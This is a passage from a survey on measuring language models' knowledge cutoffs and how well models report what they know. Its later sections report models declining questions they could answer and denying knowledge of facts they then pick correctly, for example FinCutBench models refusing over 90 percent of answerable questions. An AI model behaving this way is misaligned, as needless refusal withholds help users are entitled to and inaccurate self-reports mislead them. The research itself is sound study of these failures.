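OpenAI reports a comparison in which the model that declined more often gave only slightly fewer correct answers, a much smaller loss than in the simulation. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini declined 1 percent, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong, which is 49 fewer errors per 100 questions and 2 fewer correct answers. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how many correct answers o4-mini would have lost by declining more often. o4-mini also had few correct answers to lose because most of its answers were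 wrong, whereas most answers in the simulation were right to begin with.

The objection has little force when a model has no basis for a date. A model that declines to guess 365 unknown birthdays gives up one correct answer on average and avoids 364 wrong ones. The objection is stronger for models that can't tell dates they partly know from pure guesses, because they withhold some answers that would have been correct. The tests show signs of this problem. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 percent of questions about events after its last drop in accuracy, but also 29 percent of those from before February 2023, the period it knew best. Llama 3.1 8B, the most cautious model in the table of made-up events, was also among those that declined more often when asked about real things.

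Yona and colleagues propose that models express doubt in their answers instead of either answering flatly or not answering. This works well for dates because a model can also make them less precise. "Probably the 1980s" keeps what the model knows about the library and leaves out the day it would have made up. The doubt has to vary with how unsure the model is, because hedging every answer equally doesn't show readers which ones are more reliable.

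Yona and colleagues want the wording to reflect whether the model would give the same answer if asked again. This would flag the birthdays DeepSeek-V3 invented, since it gave three different ones in three attempts. But it would miss an invented date that the model repeats every time, which could easily happen. When Ansari asked one post-trained Gemma model for a random number from 1 to 30 and started its reply with "Answer:", the model assigned 17 a probability of almost 100 percent.

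## Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

A model that gives a wrong date may have misdated an event covered by its training data or made up a date for one that wasn't. Researchers need to know where the model's knowledge ends to tell these errors apart, and to test whether models assign too early a date to events from just before the cutoff, as most accounts of human dating error predict.

Researchers estimate effective cutoffs in two main ways. They measure how well a model predicts texts from different dates, or they ask it about events from different dates and look for the date after which its answers get worse.

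### How surprising a text is to a model

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. It combines the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's successive tokens into one number:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)
for probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8: 0.01^(−1/4) ≈ 3.2

The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a text that the model predicts perfectly. A perplexity of 3.2 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens at each step.

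*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) used perplexity to find which version of Wikipedia each of several models matches best. Wikipedia suits this because editors keep changing its pages. If a city elected a new mayor in 2021, its page names a different person before and after the election. A model that gives the old name a higher probability will have a lower perplexity on the old version.

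"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" uses about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages, with one version of each page for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each model, the paper measures the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of every version, discards the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the values in each month, and averages the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The low point is not always sharp, so the paper recommends treating the cutoff as a range of dates.

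| Model | Latest full copy of Wikipedia in the training data | Version with the lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| OLMo | March 2023 | Early 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | None, but other web pages up to February 2023 | About January 2020 |

Pythia best matches the copy its developers included in its training data. The other three models best match versions from at least three years before their training data ends.

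News articles need a different test because they don't have a new version every month. Cheng and colleagues took 500 *New York Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020 and looked for the point where perplexity began to rise. In models whose web text ended in 2020, perplexity rose early that year, as expected. News may be an easier case than Wikipedia because the training data doesn't include dozens of older versions of a 2020 news article.

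### Why the best match is often years old

Much of the text in large training sets comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases its web pages in regular batches. A batch from 2023 contains many pages that nobody has updated for years, including copies of old Wikipedia pages on other websites.

Cheng and colleagues searched several training sets totaling almost 4 trillion tokens. They looked up the ten documents most similar to each Wikipedia page and kept those that differed from some version of it by less than 20 percent of their characters. They assigned each document to the month of the closest version. In RedPajama's training data, more than 80 percent of the matches were versions from before 2023, although the data includes a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. The model's perplexity was lowest for the versions that occurred most often.

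For example, suppose the training text of Larch, the invented model, has 40 copies of a city's page that name the old mayor and 5 that name the new one. If Larch predicts the two names in those proportions, it gives the old one a probability of 40 ÷ 45 ≈ 0.89 and the new one 0.11. The old version then has the lower perplexity, even though Larch was trained on five copies of the new one.

More recent crawls have the same problem. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, used batches from March 2024 to mid-2025 and report that only about 30 to 40 percent of the web addresses had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The rest had been crawled before, though some of those pages may have changed since. They further trained six open models on crawls from after the models' cutoffs. Five of the six improved on questions about news after their cutoffs, and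 five improved on questions about news before them. They attribute the second improvement mainly to old pages in the new crawls.

Developers try to remove repeated text, but near-duplicates often get through. Cheng and colleagues found two versions of the Wikipedia page on the Qing dynasty in FalconRW's data that differed only in their footnote numbers. FalconRW's developers had excluded Wikipedia, but not copies of its pages on other sites. In another training set, two copies of the page on Natalie Portman differed only in their spacing. RedPajama's data contained the page on Adam Sandler ten times.

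Removing more duplicates would not necessarily make a model more current. Pythia's developers deliberately included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times in its training set. When they trained another version without the repeats, the sharp low point at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. Removing near-duplicates across several months of crawls can also delete updates, because an updated page may differ from the old one in just a few important facts. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) therefore removed near-duplicates only within each month.

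The version of Wikipedia with the lowest perplexity is also weak evidence of the latest event a model knows of. Larch could have been trained mostly on old copies of the city's page and still have learned about the new mayor from the news. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* repeated the Wikipedia test on newer models. OLMo 2 7B, with training data up to December 2023, best matched Wikipedia from September 2018. Across 13 models, the best match was on average 2.7 years from the training data cutoff, while an estimate based on verb tense was off by about ten months. The paper counts the 2.7 years as an error, which is somewhat unfair to a method designed to date the Wikipedia text in a model, but the gap does show that perplexity on Wikipedia is a poor way to find the training data cutoff.

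### Questions about dated news

A more direct method is to ask a model about the news, week by week, until it stops getting the answers right. Pęzik and colleagues designed LLMLagBench to do this. They grouped about 80,000 news items into stories, had DeepSeek-V3 propose around 8,400 candidate questions, and checked these by hand. The final set has 1,713 questions, about seven a week.

The check was meant to remove questions that a model could answer without having read the news. One rejected question asked for the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, but the holiday always falls on 5 May. Another, from April 2022, asked who had won the 2021 Grand National horse race, a result that had been public for a year.

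DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers, giving 2 for a match with the reference answer, 1 for a partial match and 0 for no match. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed closely with those of two human graders, with Cohen's kappa scores of 0.81 and 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

To find sudden drops, the researchers put each model's scores in date order and used an algorithm called PELT. It splits the scores into periods so that each score is close to the average for its period, and it adds a penalty for every split. Suppose Larch has average scores of 1.6, 1.5, 1.7 and 1.6 in four months and 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 in the next four. If we measure closeness by squared distance and set the penalty at 0.5:

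no split: average 0.9, total squared distance = 3.96
one split after month 4: averages 1.6 and 0.2, total = 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.54

One split is much better than none. A second would reduce the squared distance by at most 0.04 but add another 0.5 in penalty, so the algorithm stops at one. The algorithm can therefore find several drops in a model, or none, without the researchers choosing the number in advance.

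Grok-4 comes closest to having a clear cutoff. Its average score was 1.67 until it dropped on 18 November 2024, and it dropped again on 1 January 2025. Its developer, xAI, gives November 2024 as the cutoff.

Claude Sonnet 4 has two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024. The second is one month before its stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model's first round of training ended in early 2023 and that later training added only some of the news from after that.

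GPT-OSS-120B's score drops only once, in September 2023, ten months before its listed cutoff of July 2024. Even before the drop, its average score was 0.72 out of 2. A model that scores this low on older news may have been trained on text about events in early 2024 without retaining enough to answer questions about them.

### Refusals that look like ignorance

LLMLagBench gives no credit when a model declines to answer, so a drop in a model's average score can mean that it knows less or that it declines more often. If every refusal scored 0, dividing the average score by the share of questions the model attempted gives its average score on those questions.

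| Model and period | Average score | Declined | Score per attempted question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after that | 0.05 | 95.1% | about 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, to September 2023 | 0.72 | 5.9% | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, after that | 0.19 | 32.2% | 0.28 |

On the questions it answered, Claude Sonnet 4 scored the same after February 2023 as before, so its first drop comes entirely from declining more often. It may have known less about this period and correctly declined the questions it couldn't answer, or it may have known almost as much but been more cautious about recent events because of its post-training. These scores don't show which. GPT-OSS-120B's answers, by contrast, got worse.

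The questions may also have contributed to the drop in February 2023. Twelve of the 35 models tested, from nine developers, had their first drop that month. Nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a round of training at the same time. The questions may have become harder around then, or the web text that many developers use may have covered the news less fully. Harder questions alone don't easily explain the drop, because Grok-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had none that month. Researchers could test whether harder questions played a part by comparing each model's scores with the average for models whose knowledge clearly extends past 2023. A drop caused by harder questions would mostly disappear in that comparison.

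An instruction can sometimes get a model to answer a question it would otherwise decline. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes asking GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. GPT-4o replied that it knew of no such meeting. When an instruction gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that they had met in San Francisco on 15 November. It may have guessed, since in October the press was already discussing a visit. But if it knew, the sharp drop that LLMLagBench found for GPT-4o in late October 2023 may partly reflect the date after which OpenAI trained the model to stop answering.

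Lucky guesses have the opposite effect, making a model seem to know about events it never read about. Pęzik and colleagues tested a version of Mistral Small that another developer had trained further. On 252 questions from after its cutoff, it got full marks on 7.9 percent and half marks on 10.7 percent, through guesses and grading errors. That is an average of about 0.27 out of 2, so GPT-OSS-120B's 0.19 after its drop is no evidence of any remaining knowledge. The original Mistral Small attempted only 15 questions about 2025 and got all of them wrong. Lucky guesses are too rare to hide a large drop, but they could hide the last traces of a model's knowledge.

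### Recall of market movements

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measures cutoffs for one task, forecasting markets from monthly economic data. Jia told models only the month and asked which way the market had moved, repeating the question 20 times for each month from January 2005 to June 2026. The effective cutoff is the last month for which a model gave an outcome in more than a tenth of its replies.

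This counts answers whether or not they are right, so a model that always guesses would seem to have no cutoff. Jia therefore also checked how often the remembered direction was correct in earlier months. Three small Llama models were right in 43 to 50 percent of months, no better than chance, so Jia reports no cutoff for them. The other twelve models had cutoffs between December 2023 and October 2025. Seven of them also have an official date from their developer. For the two Claude models, this date is the reliable knowledge cutoff.

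| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | May 2024 | 8 months earlier |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | June 2024 | 7 months earlier |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 | 6 months earlier |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2024 | 4 months earlier |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | October 2025 | 3 months earlier |
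| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | None |
| GPT-5.4-mini | August 2025 | September 2025 | 1 month later |

The one-month difference for GPT-5.4-mini is too small to mean much. Changing the threshold from 10 percent to anywhere between 5 and 20 percent moved most cutoffs by a month at most, but it moved Kimi K2.6's by up to nine months. Changing the randomness of another model's replies moved its cutoff by four months.

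The accuracy check detects guessing, but not refusals to answer questions the model could answer correctly. If a developer trained a model to be cautious about the last few months of its data, its measured cutoff would be too early. Five of the seven models in the table have early measured cutoffs, but thin coverage of those months would have the same effect.

### One model, several cutoffs

Some models have now been through more than one of these tests, and the results can be years apart.

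| Model | Stated cutoff | Wikipedia perplexity | News questions, last drop | Market direction | Financial figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | March 2023 | None (guessing) | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | Not tested | September 2023 | December 2023 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Not tested | September 2023 | Not tested | Mid-2021 |
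| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | Not tested | June 2024 | June 2024 | Not tested |

The last column comes from *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which asked models multiple-choice questions about American economic figures, share prices and interest rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. In the basic version, a model had to choose a value, so declining to answer couldn't mask its knowledge. The paper excluded the 47 percent of numerical questions that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, so that such guesses wouldn't count as knowledge. Random guessing would be right about 27 percent of the time on the remaining questions.

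One study defines the end of a model's knowledge as the last quarter in which its accuracy was above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy for 2015 to 2020. For a model that was right 60 percent of the time in those years, the threshold would be 43.5 percent. By this measure, GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama 3.3 70B's ended in the second quarter of 2021, two and a half years before its stated cutoff and more than two years before its last drop in accuracy on news questions.

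Llama's training text probably contained some financial news from after mid-2021, so a more plausible explanation is that exact figures are harder to remember than events. Many articles may report a chief executive's resignation, but far fewer give one company's closing share price at the end of a particular month. Llama answered only 43 percent of the financial questions correctly overall, so even a small decline could bring its accuracy close to chance.

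A model's size can also affect the result. Gemma 3 4B's only drop on the news questions came in January 2024, four months before the last drop of the larger Gemma 3 27B, although Google gives both the same cutoff. Llama 3.1 8B's drop came six months before the 70B version's last one. However, when Cheng and colleagues compared models of different sizes within a family, the same Wikipedia version had the lowest perplexity at every size. Small models may learn the wording of a period about as well as large ones but remember fewer individual facts from it.

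The age of the training text matters more for some subjects than for others. *TiC-LM* reports that models trained month by month on web crawls did better on mathematics when their training data continued to include older pages. The same pages could make them worse on PyTorch, a programming library that changes quickly. A model trained on a lot of text from 2019 may therefore be nearly up to date on algebra but several years behind on software.

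Even for a single fact, the result can depend on how the question is worded. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested whether models had learned about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. Most models that knew about the reform still gave the old answer to a plain question, but gave the new one when the question mentioned the reform. Their effective cutoff would therefore appear to fall before the reform in a test with only plain questions, and after it in a test that mentions the reform. The plain version better predicts what someone who types in an old address will get.

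### Choosing a method

For most commercial models, dated questions are the only practical choice because they require only the model's written answers. Measuring perplexity requires the probability of every token, which developers of closed models often don't provide. It also requires dated versions of the same text, though Cheng and colleagues got consistent results with as few as 100 pages per month.

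Questions are more work to prepare, and they lose their value if they end up in a model's training data, so Pęzik and colleagues keep theirs private. Running them is fairly cheap. Jia spent $19 to $30 per mid-priced model on a full set of tests, only some of which were for finding the cutoff.

Perplexity has the advantage that researchers have checked its results against training data, which is possible only when the data is public, as it is for OLMo. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone says the team also applied the method to some closed models but couldn't verify those results. Jia, like Pęzik and colleagues, could compare dates only with what developers had published. Running the news questions on OLMo would show whether the drops correspond to anything in the training data, such as the end of a particular source.

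### How far to trust a published cutoff

Most of these tests put the end of a model's knowledge before the published date. This is dangerous for someone who wants current tax advice, because the model may not know recent rules that the published date suggests it knows. Researchers who test forecasting worry instead that a model's knowledge extends past the published date. They ask models to predict events from after the cutoff, and the test is worthless if a model has already read how those events turned out.

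Paleka and colleagues warn researchers not to treat a stated cutoff as a guarantee that a model has read nothing later. Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable. A cutoff may cover only the pre-training text, and user ratings collected afterward can reveal a little about later events. The instructions a developer adds to its app can also contain news. Those for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned the American presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's knowledge ended in November 2024.

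A model's release date is a safer limit because its weights normally don't change after release, although a developer can still update its instructions. Paleka and colleagues also suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The shorter the time between cutoff and release, the closer this comes to using the release date.

Researchers sometimes look for memorized outcomes by comparing a model's forecasts for events before and after its cutoff. If the forecasts for the earlier events are much better, the model may have known the results. But *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that forecasts also get worse as a model's background knowledge goes out of date. A gap can therefore appear even if the model has memorized nothing.

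Using the same cutoff for every model causes further errors. In one of Jia's tests, models had to work out the date of economic data with the date removed. Claude Sonnet 5 named the right year for 11 of the 16 months after January 2025 for which it gave a usable answer, or 69 percent. But its measured cutoff was October 2025, so for many of those months it could have remembered the figures instead of reasoning out the date. For the months after its own cutoff, it was right in 3 cases out of 8.

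## Comparing what models say they know with what they know

Asking a model when its knowledge ends is easier than testing it with hundreds of dated questions, so few people will run the test. The date the model gives is often more than a year off, and usually too early. Models also misjudge whether they know individual facts, and some regularly pick the right value from a list while denying that they know it.

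### Self-reported cutoffs

Pęzik and colleagues asked the 35 models in LLMLagBench for their own cutoffs. For 33 of them, the answer can be compared with the month when the model's accuracy on news questions last dropped. (Of the other two, one answered only "2023" and one never had a drop.) Twenty-one models gave a date that was too early, nine gave one that was too late, and three gave the right month. The median answer was seven months too early. At least ten models were more than a year early, and none was more than nine months late.

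| Model | Self-reported cutoff | Last drop in accuracy | Error in months | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | September 2023 | −24 | July 2024 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2021 | September 2023 | −23 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | October 2023 | January 2025 | −15 | November 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | December 2024 | −8 | January 2025 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | 0 | October 2023 |
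| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | September 2023 | +3 | December 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | March 2023 | +9 | December 2023 |

These errors are approximate because some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives Grok-4's answer as both October and November 2023, and it lists two answers for Gemini 2.0 Flash, September 2021 and 2023. Command R+'s answer counts as one month early, but another table dates the model's drop a month earlier, which would make the answer exact.

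The late answers are more accurate when compared with the developers' own dates. Of the 23 models whose developers state a cutoff, six gave that date, 17 gave an earlier one, and none gave a later one. All four Llama models gave the month that Meta publishes, and their answers count as late only because their accuracy on news fell before that month. Jia's test of market directions put the end of Llama 3.1 70B's knowledge at December 2023, which is the month that model gave.

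Llama may be giving this date without any knowledge of itself, by copying it from the prompt. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), the template that wraps a user's prompt for Llama includes a line giving December 2023 as the cutoff. The template for GPT-OSS also has a cutoff line, yet both GPT-OSS models answered September 2021. Either the line was missing from their prompts in this test or the models did not use it.

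Some wrong dates come up repeatedly. Six models from five developers named October 2023, GPT-4o's stated cutoff, and several named September 2021, GPT-3.5's cutoff, perhaps because their training text discusses GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

A self-reported cutoff is also a poor guide to which questions a model will attempt. GPT-OSS-120B reported a cutoff of September 2021, but it tried to answer about two-thirds of the news questions from after September 2023, by which point its accuracy had already collapsed.

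All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Pęzik and colleagues' online leaderboard lists no self-reported cutoffs for the newer models. GPT-5, at least, came much closer when Qian and colleagues asked for its cutoff. It answered October 2024, one month after the date OpenAI publishes.

### One choice for the answer and the claim

A model can state its cutoff correctly and still be unable to tell which earlier facts it remembers. Qian and colleagues compared what models claim to know with what they know, fact by fact, using the financial questions that also gave the cutoffs for GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 in the previous section. Their benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated American facts, made up of 1,353 monthly economic figures, such as inflation, mortgage rates and the oil price, 540 month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest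 rate. An answer counts as right if it matches the value published at the time, which avoids the problem Crane and colleagues had with revised GDP figures.

Take inflation in June 2023. The plain question offers 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 percent, and the model picks one. In the claim question each value appears twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once as the best guess of a model that does not. The model now has eight options, and its single choice contains both an answer and a claim. (Another version, with a declared past date, tests whether a model can set aside what it knows.)

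After removing the numerical questions that last month's figure would answer, the researchers had 1,007 left for the score on knowledge. The Federal Reserve questions needed a different control, because a model could get 78 percent of them right by always answering "unchanged". The researchers averaged accuracy across rises, cuts and no change, so this strategy scores only one third. The chance level of 27 percent combines the two kinds of question:

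(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) ÷ 1,340 ≈ 0.27

The numerical control is fairly strict, because a model that only repeated last month's figure would score zero on those 1,007 questions, well below chance.

### How far the claims match

The last two columns below give accuracy on the plain question, split by the model's answer to the claim question about the same fact.

| Model | Right | Claims to know | Right where it claims to know | Right where it denies knowing |
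|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 claimed to know half as many facts as it got right, while the two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70 percent of the facts but had accuracy not far above chance. The claims still carry some information, since all four larger models were more accurate on the facts they claimed to know, even among facts from the same period. Within the same period, the difference in accuracy was 39 percentage points for GPT-4o, 18 for GPT-5 and only 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5's difference is about half the raw one in the table, much of which comes from GPT-5 denying knowledge of everything after its cutoff.

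The first two columns make underclaiming look more common than it is. They cover different sets of facts, since accuracy is measured on the 1,340 controlled facts and claims on all 2,226. Also, a model that knew none of the facts and said so would still get 27 percent right, so it would appear to underclaim.

Both problems have a rough remedy. The paper gives the share of controlled facts that each larger model denied knowing, separately for the periods before and after its knowledge ended. If we also assume that a model either knows a fact or guesses at random, we can remove the lucky guesses. For GPT-5:

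denied: (0.46 × 1,109 + 1.00 × 231) ÷ 1,340 ≈ 0.55, so it claimed to know about 45 percent
known: (0.76 − 0.27) ÷ (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.67

| Model | Known, without lucky guesses | Claimed, same facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 52% |

By this measure, only GPT-5 clearly underclaims overall, GPT-4o is close to right, and Llama claims to know more than twice as much as it does. DeepSeek-V3.2's near-perfect match is misleading because its many errors in both directions cancelled out, as early and late dates can in a mean signed error. It was wrong about 35 percent of the facts it claimed to know and right about 48 percent of those it claimed not to know.

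The wording of the question also matters. When the researchers asked models to predict a value rather than recall it, still without giving a date, GPT-4o's claims rose from 20 to 33 percent and Llama's from 48 to 63 percent, while GPT-5's hardly changed.

### Right answers that a model disowns

Qian and colleagues study this because of backtests, in which researchers test a model's forecasting by having it "forecast" past events. A researcher might discard every fact the model claims to know and treat the rest as fair tests. With GPT-5, that would keep 46 percent of the facts from before its knowledge ended, and GPT-5 gets 75 percent of those right. For example, it denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021 and then "guessed" $55.51, which was correct to the cent.

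The question listed $55.51 as an option, so choosing it didn't require perfect recall. The options are about one typical monthly change apart, so a vague memory that Intel traded around $55 would probably have been enough. A model that remembers only this is right to say that it doesn't know the price. Recognizing a value is also easier than producing it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, the strongest models failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of the facts directly, or 11 to 12 percent when they could reason first, although they had stored nearly all of them.

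Partial memory of this kind fits GPT-5's results well. If the model claims to know a value only when it is almost certain, it should nearly always be right when it does so, and it was right 95 percent of the time. It should also be right fairly often when it denies knowing. A simple further test is to measure how far off the wrong answers are. A model with a rough memory should miss by one option more often than by two or three, whereas a model that guesses blindly should not. The paper scores answers only as right or wrong, but the data for this test must exist.

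GPT-5 could also have inferred the values from general trends instead of remembering them. If so, it should have done nearly as well on the months just after its knowledge ended.

| Model | Right on denied facts, before its knowledge ended | Right on denied facts, afterward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 27% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell almost to chance, so extrapolation explains little of the 75 percent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a model that can't recall one month's figure may recall the figures for the months before and after it and estimate from those. After its knowledge ends, it has only earlier figures, which become increasingly out of date. But estimating from the months on either side still relies on memory. A capable model with an earlier training cutoff would be a cleaner control.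 The researchers tried 11 small models whose training text ended between 2014 and 2022, but these scored 25 to 29 percent both before and after their cutoffs, so they couldn't show how accurately a better model could estimate from trends alone.

### Trained modesty

Developers may also have trained their models to deny knowing exact figures. GPT-5 got 59 percent of the share prices right but claimed to know only 5 percent of them, and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 49 percent right and claimed to know 2 percent. For the Federal Reserve's decisions, where the answer is just "raised", "lowered" or "unchanged", the share the larger models claimed to know was much closer to the share they got right. Such training could explain this difference, but so could partial memory, because an exact price is harder to remember than the direction of a rate change.

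Experiments on other tasks show that training can make a model decline questions it could answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that models trained with heavy penalties for wrong answers declined some questions that models trained with lighter penalties often got right. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added the option "Unknown" to true-or-false logic questions, and three models chose it for about a third of them. When the researchers removed the option and repeated the questions the models had marked "Unknown", the models got about 66 percent right, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The models had originally described at least 94 percent of these questions as unanswerable.

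When an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown", models chose it almost as often, so simply offering an alternative to the substantive answers seems to matter. The effect nearly vanished on questions with four options, though, which makes it a doubtful explanation for FinDendro. A general tendency to deny knowing also can't explain the results for the Qwen models, which had the same option to deny knowing but mostly didn't choose it.

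The strongest evidence that training makes models understate what they know comes from newer models. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,800 four-option questions about Chinese and American finance from January to September 2026. In one version of the test the models had to choose an answer, and in the other they could say they didn't know.

| Model | Right when forced to choose | Declined when allowed | Right when it chose to answer |
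|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54% | 96% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 87% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36% | 83% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 85% | 70% |

Some of these refusals were justified, because Astra's accuracy had fallen to its lower level by June 2026. But the paper's averages imply that it got about 72 percent of the questions about January to May right. When it could decline, it answered only 3.6 percent of all the questions. Even if all those answers were about January to May, it declined more than 93 percent of the questions about those months. Most of the questions about those months concern dates before Astra's stated cutoff of 30 April.

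The instructions may have encouraged this. They told models to decline only when "the available information is insufficient" and mentioned that there was no internet search. A model could take "available information" to mean the text of the question, which never contains the answer.

Partial memory can't explain the difference between Sol and Terra, which belong to the same series and had the same instructions. Sol got slightly more right when forced to choose, yet declined far more often when it could. If refusals depended only on how much a model knows, Sol should have declined less. Sol apparently needs to be surer before it answers, and its higher accuracy on the questions it did answer supports this. Partial memory can explain why models' guesses about things they say they don't know are so often right, but how sure a model must be before it claims to know something seems to depend largely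 on its training.

### Where the claims stop

If a model's claims to know facts dropped off when its knowledge did, they would help locate its cutoff, even if the model denied knowing many facts that it knew. Qian and colleagues measured the claim boundary, the last quarter from which a model claimed to know facts at more than half its rate for 2015 to 2020.

| Model | Knowledge ends | Claim boundary | Self-reported cutoff |
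|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | October 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Third quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | July 2024 |
| GPT-4o | First quarter of 2023 | Second quarter of 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Second quarter of 2021 | First quarter of 2023 | December 2023 |

Llama kept claiming to know figures for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to about chance. Its claims stopped around February 2023, when its accuracy on news questions first dropped. This may be because Llama claims to know a figure when it is familiar with the period in general, much as people treat a detailed memory as a sign that an event was recent, but nobody has tested this. Most of its excess claims concerned economic figures, where it claimed to know 53 percent and got 32 percent right. It claimed to know fewer share prices than it got right, as did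 the three other larger models. Whether a model claims too much or too little therefore depends on the subject as well as the model.

The claim boundary can also differ from the cutoff that a model reports. Llama gives December 2023 as its cutoff when asked, but it mostly doesn't claim to know individual facts dated after the end of March. Someone who relied on the reported cutoff would expect Llama to claim knowledge of figures that it says it doesn't know.

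Some of these boundaries are sensitive to the thresholds used to set them. When the researchers lowered the thresholds for both boundaries, GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six. Llama's gap stayed at six or seven quarters, and the dates for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved by at most a quarter.

Many, but not all, of the larger models underclaim, especially on exact figures. A model that underclaims can still put the claim boundary in the right place. GPT-5 denied knowing nearly half of the controlled facts from before its knowledge ended and all 231 from afterward. Its last drop on the news questions came in October 2024, within weeks of where its claims about financial facts stop. Its claims are therefore useful for estimating when its knowledge ends, but unreliable for identifying which earlier facts it knows.

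## Where a model's sense of the current year comes from

To work out someone's age, a model has to subtract their birth year from what it takes to be the current year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues measured that current year in two ways. The associative current year is the one implied by the verb tenses a model prefers, and the declarative current year is the one it names when asked. The two can be more than a decade apart in the same model, and they seem to come from different stages of training. This may help explain why so many models report a cutoff that is too early, because the proposed causes of that error also lie in different stages.

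### The year implied by verb tense

The associative test gives a model the start of a sentence, "In [year] there", and compares the probabilities of the next word. After "In 1960 there", a model should favor "was" or "were", and after "In 2045 there" it should favor "will". For each year, the researchers compare the total probability of "was" and "were" with the total for "is", "are" and "will". The associative current year is the first year for which the second total is higher. The researchers group "is" and "are" with "will" because English often uses the present tense for planned events, as in "In 2025 there is an election".

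Suppose Larch, the invented model with training data to June 2025, gives these probabilities:

| Year in the prompt | "was", "were" | "is", "are", "will" |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 81% | 12% |
| 2023 | 66% | 27% |
| 2024 | 41% | 52% |
| 2025 | 15% | 78% |

Larch's associative current year is 2024, one year before its data ends.

Van Adrichem and colleagues ran the test on 13 base models, which have had no post-training. They also ran a version that adds a month to the prompt.

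| Model | Training data cutoff | Associative current year | Year and month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B and 1.4B | September 2020 | 2020 | January 2021 |
| Pythia 6.9B | September 2020 | 2019 | July 2020 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | September 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
| GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | 2019 | November 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 | January 2023 |
| FalconRW 7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 |
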